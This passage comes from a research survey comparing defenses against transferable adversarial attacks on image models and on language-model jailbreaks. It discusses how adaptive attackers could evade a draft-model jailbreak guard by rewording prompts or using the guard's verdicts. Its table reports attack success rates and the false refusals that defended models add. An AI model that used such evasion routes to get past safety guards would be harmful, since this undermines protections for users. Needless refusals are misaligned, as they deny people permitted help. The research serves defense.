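An adaptive attacker needs a prompt that draws a harmful answer from the main model but not from the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that such prompts are hard to find by following gradients, because the two models split text into different tokens. They didn't test this with an attack. The argument doesn't cover attackers who reword prompts or rely on a guard's verdicts, since neither method needs gradients. A large model can understand some disguised requests that a tiny one can't, and if the draft model answers with nonsense, the guard has nothing harmful to detect.

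This defense is also in tension with the others, because draft models are useful only if attacks on the main model work on them too. A developer who managed to give the main model unusual weaknesses would make its draft models worse at spotting attacks that exploit those weaknesses.

### The defenses compared

The table lists the defenses' main results. For the image defenses, "direct access" means the attacker could inspect the defended model or ensemble. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

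| Defense | Effect on transfer | Cost | Adaptive or direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | Errors under the strongest transferred attack fell from 51% to 34% (Inception v3) | 1.6 points more errors on unaltered pictures, longer training | About 65% errors with direct access |
| PubDef | 62% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack, against 36% for the best adversarially trained model (ImageNet) | About 2 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures | 0% accuracy with direct access, 9% after 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 |
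| ADP | 60% to 70% of attacks still transferred between members | About 10% more training time | 0% accuracy with direct access |
| GAL | More than 80% still transferred between two of three members | – | Less robust than DVERGE with direct access |
| DVERGE | 3% to 6% transferred between members | Training about as slow as adversarial training | Low accuracy with direct access |
| TRS with adversarial training | 67% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack, against 69% for the best single model (CIFAR-10) | About 9 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures | – |
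| AnchorRep | Transferred suffixes that succeeded fell from 36% to 1.1% (Mistral) | Up to 13 points more false refusals, depending on the model and test | Rewording still succeeded 42% of the time on Llama-3 |
| Draft models | Uses transfer to detect attacks: 57% fewer missed suffixes, 8% fewer missed fluent jailbreaks | Up to about a second per detected attack | Argued to be difficult, but not tested |
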